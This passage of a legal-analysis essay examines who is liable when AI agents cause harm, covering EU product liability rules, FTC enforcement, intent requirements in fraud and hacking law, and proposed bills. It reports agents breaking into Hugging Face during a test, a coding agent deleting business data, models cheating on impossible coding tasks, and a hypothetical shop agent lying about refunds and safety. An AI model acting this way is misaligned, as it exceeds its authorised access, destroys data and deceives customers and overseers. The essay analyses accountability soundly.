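The defence of foreseeability matters most for the responsibility gap. The maker of Matthias's lift could not tell a Californian court that the lift had decided by itself to leave the executive waiting, but it could argue, as Matthias did, that nobody could have foreseen the wait. AB 316 therefore stops companies from blaming the machine, but it does not guarantee that anyone will be liable. The defence would probably be of little use to the heater shop, because any business should by now expect a chatbot to say something false occasionally.

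### Europe's new rules for defective software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not careless, and expressly counts software as a product. It applies to products that companies first put on the EU market or into service after 8 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 rules. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

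An injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider any ability to keep learning after it is sold. According to the preamble of the EU directive, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop "unexpected behaviour" should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. This is close to the opposite of Matthias's conclusion, because it treats unpredictability as the manufacturer's risk.

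The directive also makes a defect easier to prove. If a developer fails to disclose relevant evidence that a court has required, the court presumes that the product was defective. It can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the injured person has shown that a defect is likely. The developer can try to rebut either presumption.

A developer can still escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Not knowing about the defect is not enough. This defence leaves part of the responsibility gap open, although EU countries may remove the defence in some circumstances. A developer cannot escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale if it came from a software update under the developer's control.

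The directive's main limit is the kind of harm it covers: death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used professionally. It does not cover purely financial loss, so the heater customer has no claim. PocketOS would not have had one either, because the coding agent deleted business data.

The result might change if someone's property were damaged. Suppose a customer reports that her heater smells of burning and asks for a refund. To keep the sale, the agent tells her that the smell is normal, and the heater then sets fire to her living room. She could claim against the heater's manufacturer. It is less clear whether she could also claim against the agent's developer, because the directive treats AI systems, but not information, as products. A court would have to decide whether the false reassurance was a defect in the software or bad information.

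In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for cases based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. Courts would also have presumed that a company's breach of a duty of care caused what its AI did, if the breach had probably influenced it. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that October. People who suffer a purely financial loss therefore still depend on each country's own rules about fault and proof.

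### What the Federal Trade Commission can do

Regulators can act when many people each lose too little to sue. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A false refund promise is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their decision. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the shop meant to mislead anyone, and it can deal with all 100 broken promises together. Customers cannot sue under this federal law, but many states have similar laws that they can use.

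How far the FTC will go against developers is less clear. In 2024 it penalised Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool that could produce fake customer reviews. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, objected to penalising the developer of a general tool for other people's possible misuse of it. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that the agency cancelled the order after Ferguson became chairman.

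Ferguson took a firmer line after the break-in at Hugging Face. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, the chairman criticised companies for talking about AI agents as if they were people, and saw this as an attempt to avoid liability. Ferguson argued that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does so, nobody asks, "Oh, what do we do about the tool?" Ferguson also said it was too early for new laws.

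This is Samuel's view of machines, and it fits the Hugging Face case badly because OpenAI told its agents to pass a test, not to attack another company. But Ferguson does not need the comparison to be accurate, since consumer protection law can apply without proof that anyone intended the harm. BNN Bloomberg's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that Ferguson also suggested developers should be liable if agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests end up hacking someone.

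On 30 September a senior FTC official told Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI laboratories. The FTC planned to demand information and compel testimony, including from METR, which had studied the agents' behaviour. Reuters described this as the first official US regulatory action on rogue AI agents.

To establish that a practice is unfair, the FTC must show that it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid. That could be difficult here because the direct victim was a company. The FTC might have an easier case if an AI company broke a public promise. Several AI companies signed safety commitments at the White House on 29 September, and President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan argues that the FTC can enforce them, presumably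 because a company that advertises safeguards it does not have is deceiving the public.

### Crimes that require intent

To convict the heater shop's owner of fraud, a prosecutor would have to prove that the owner knew about the false promise and meant to deceive. If a human assistant had lied to make the sale, an American court could often treat the assistant's intent as the shop's. An AI agent is not an employee and has no intent that a court recognises. The shop could therefore replace a lying salesperson with a program that makes the same false promise, and the customer would lose the same $40 without anyone having committed fraud.

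The owner has less protection after reading the complaints. An owner who knows that the agent makes false promises but still leaves it running may well intend the result. Courts sometimes treat people as knowing a fact if they strongly suspected it and deliberately avoided finding out. That rule could apply to a shop owner who behaved like the participants who turned the dial towards profit in the die-roll experiments.

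American hacking law raises the same problem. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm said that if reports on the Hugging Face incident replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee", they "would read like a criminal indictment". But *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that prosecutors using the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, must prove that the defendant intended the access and knew the facts that made it unauthorised. No one at OpenAI had asked the agents to break into Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the present law.

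Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks this defence weakens with each incident. Only the first company whose agents did this can say it didn't know they could. After a second, third or fourth incident, Kajunju argues, AI companies are acting knowingly.

This is a persuasive argument for blame, but perhaps not for a conviction under this law. A company that runs a test after several break-ins knows it risks another. That does not mean it intends its agents to enter a particular company's computers, any more than someone who drives too fast intends to hit a particular cyclist. The usual legal term for knowingly taking an unjustified risk is recklessness, which fits these facts better than intent.

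Intent is less of an obstacle when a company designs its agent to enter a particular site. With users' permission, Perplexity's shopping agent logged into their Amazon accounts to buy things for them. In March 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked the agent under the same hacking law because Amazon had not given permission, and by June the case was before an appeals court, according to PYMNTS. Perplexity had chosen the means as well as the goal, so it could hardly claim that the access was accidental.

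On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The group wants a court order that bars OpenAI and its agents from accessing other people's systems without permission, and is not asking for damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Even if AB 316 applies, it may not decide the case, because it would stop OpenAI from blaming its agents but would not prove that OpenAI knew what they were doing.

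### Proposals for rogue agents

Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, had announced a bill the day before that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. The bill would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies, and to users who deploy agents to commit crimes. A recklessness standard would not require proof that a company wanted the break-in. A court would ask what the company knew about the danger and what it did about it, and OpenAI's earlier security alerts would be relevant to both.

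Ohm urged Congress to consider strict liability when AI agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure. Developers would have to pay even if they had been careful, which could affect whether they run a dangerous test. Suppose a test is worth $1 million to a developer, but after every reasonable precaution there is a 3% chance that the agents will escape and do $50 million of damage to others. The expected harm is 0.03 × $50 million = $1.5 million. A careful developer could run the test under negligence law and leave others to bear the loss, but under strict liability it would expect to lose $0.5 million and would probably cancel the test.

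That is a good result if only the developer benefits from the test. But a test that reveals a dangerous ability before a model's release also benefits the public, and strict liability could discourage such tests. It would also give companies more reason to hide incidents. At the hearing, Senator Andy Kim worried that many incidents might never become public, so strict liability would probably need to be paired with a duty to report them.

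The draft SAFE AI Act goes in a similar direction by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, as Transformer reports in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). In early December it was only a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Under such a rule, a developer could no longer escape liability by showing that nobody intended the break-in. Hugging Face looks like a clear third party. The heater customer might be one too, in which case the developer could have to pay for a lie that the shop's own goal encouraged. Much would depend on whether a careful developer could still avoid liability, and on how the law divided responsibility between developer and deployer.

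Farrar (2026) reports in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* that Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard propose treating AI systems rather like animals. They take the idea from medieval English law, which distinguished ordinary dogs from dangerous ones and from wild foxes and wolves. Their "canine agentic framework" sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether someone can answer for them.

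| | Someone can answer for it | No one clearly can |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | "Pomeranian": a city's chatbot that gives businesses bad legal advice. The city corrects it and compensates anyone harmed. | "Fox": a freely available model that thousands of people copy and change. People mostly tolerate it, but its creator could be liable for malice or extreme carelessness. |
| High risk | "Pit bull": a system that controls a car or ranks emergency patients. It needs closer regulation, and the manufacturer or hospital can be liable. | "Wolf": a network of agents that earns money and creates more agents. Existing law might reach nobody. |

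The heater shop's agent is a Pomeranian, and its owner should pay. Farrar presents the Hugging Face incident as a version of the wolf scenario, but that seems wrong because OpenAI had started the test, could stop it, and later identified the agents as its own. The agents were more like escaped pit bulls. Calling them wolves suggests that there was no owner to hold liable.

Animal law also offers a useful answer to the problem of intent. Under an old common-law rule, owners were strictly liable for a dog's bite if they already knew the dog was dangerous. A similar rule for AI would put Kajunju's argument about repeated incidents into practice without requiring proof that a company meant to break in. It would work less well for foxes and wolves, which have no clear owner.

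### Whether developers still escape

In a December article, Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, holds that there are still essential gaps in liability for AI agents, especially for the companies that develop the models. The heater case gives some support to this:

1. The customer's contract is with the shop, so she cannot use it against the developer.
2. Courts are often reluctant to let people sue a company they never dealt with over a purely financial loss, and the new EU directive does not cover such losses.
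3. The shop could try to recover its money from the developer, but the developer's terms of service may limit this.
4. Nobody at the developer intended the lie, so there was no fraud.
5. The developer therefore pays little or nothing, even if its training made the agent willing to lie for a sale.

The third step depends on bargaining power. A small shop has to accept the developer's standard terms, while an airline might be able to negotiate. Frankfurt Kurnit points out that such terms do not bind consumers or regulators, and that a court may look at who actually designed or controlled the agent.

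An injured person usually has an easier case against the deployer than against the developer, but some developers have already faced claims. A court allowed discrimination claims to proceed against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, on the theory that it had acted as an agent of the employers. The decision did not establish that Workday had discriminated. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI on the theory that its product was defective or lacked adequate safeguards.

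Holding the deployer liable is reasonable when the deployer can best prevent the harm. The heater shop knows its refund policy and can test whether the agent states it correctly. But the shop cannot retrain the model, and the tests on impossible coding tasks suggest that a developer's training affects how readily a model cheats. If only shops pay for the harm, developers have less reason to train models to be honest, although shops may switch to more honest models.

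### Whether existing law is enough

The opposite view is that courts and regulators should first use the laws they have. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe. Ferguson would consider new powers only after product liability and consumer protection law had proved insufficient, and warned against letting the established AI companies choose how the government regulates them. The warning is sensible because large companies can afford to comply with complicated rules that might keep smaller competitors out.

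Lina Khan, who led the FTC before Ferguson, also wants the government to enforce existing laws against AI companies, according to Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'* (2026). But she does not think this is enough. ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026) reports that she also called on Congress to help regulate AI.

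The best argument for relying on existing law is that it has always dealt with harm from things that cannot be held responsible, such as dogs and defective boilers. Ohm praised the common law, which judges develop case by case, as flexible enough to apply old principles of liability to new situations. The heater case supports this argument because the customer has a good contract claim, a regulator could act for everyone the agent misled, and neither has to decide whether a machine can lie.

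Ohm nevertheless wants new legislation, partly because courts could need years of confusing decisions to settle how the old principles apply. Criminal law is also less flexible, because people need to know in advance what counts as a crime. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, argues that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, and that Congress may need to act. Antitrust law has a similar weakness when it requires an agreement, as the RealPage case suggests.

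Existing law therefore seems adequate for the refund, at least if a regulator is willing to pursue small losses. It can probably also deal with a developer that ignores clear warnings, because Hugging Face could sue for negligence without proving intent. It does least for the victims of a developer that took every reasonable precaution. Even with better enforcement, they would usually have to bear a financial loss themselves unless a rule such as strict liability made the developer pay.
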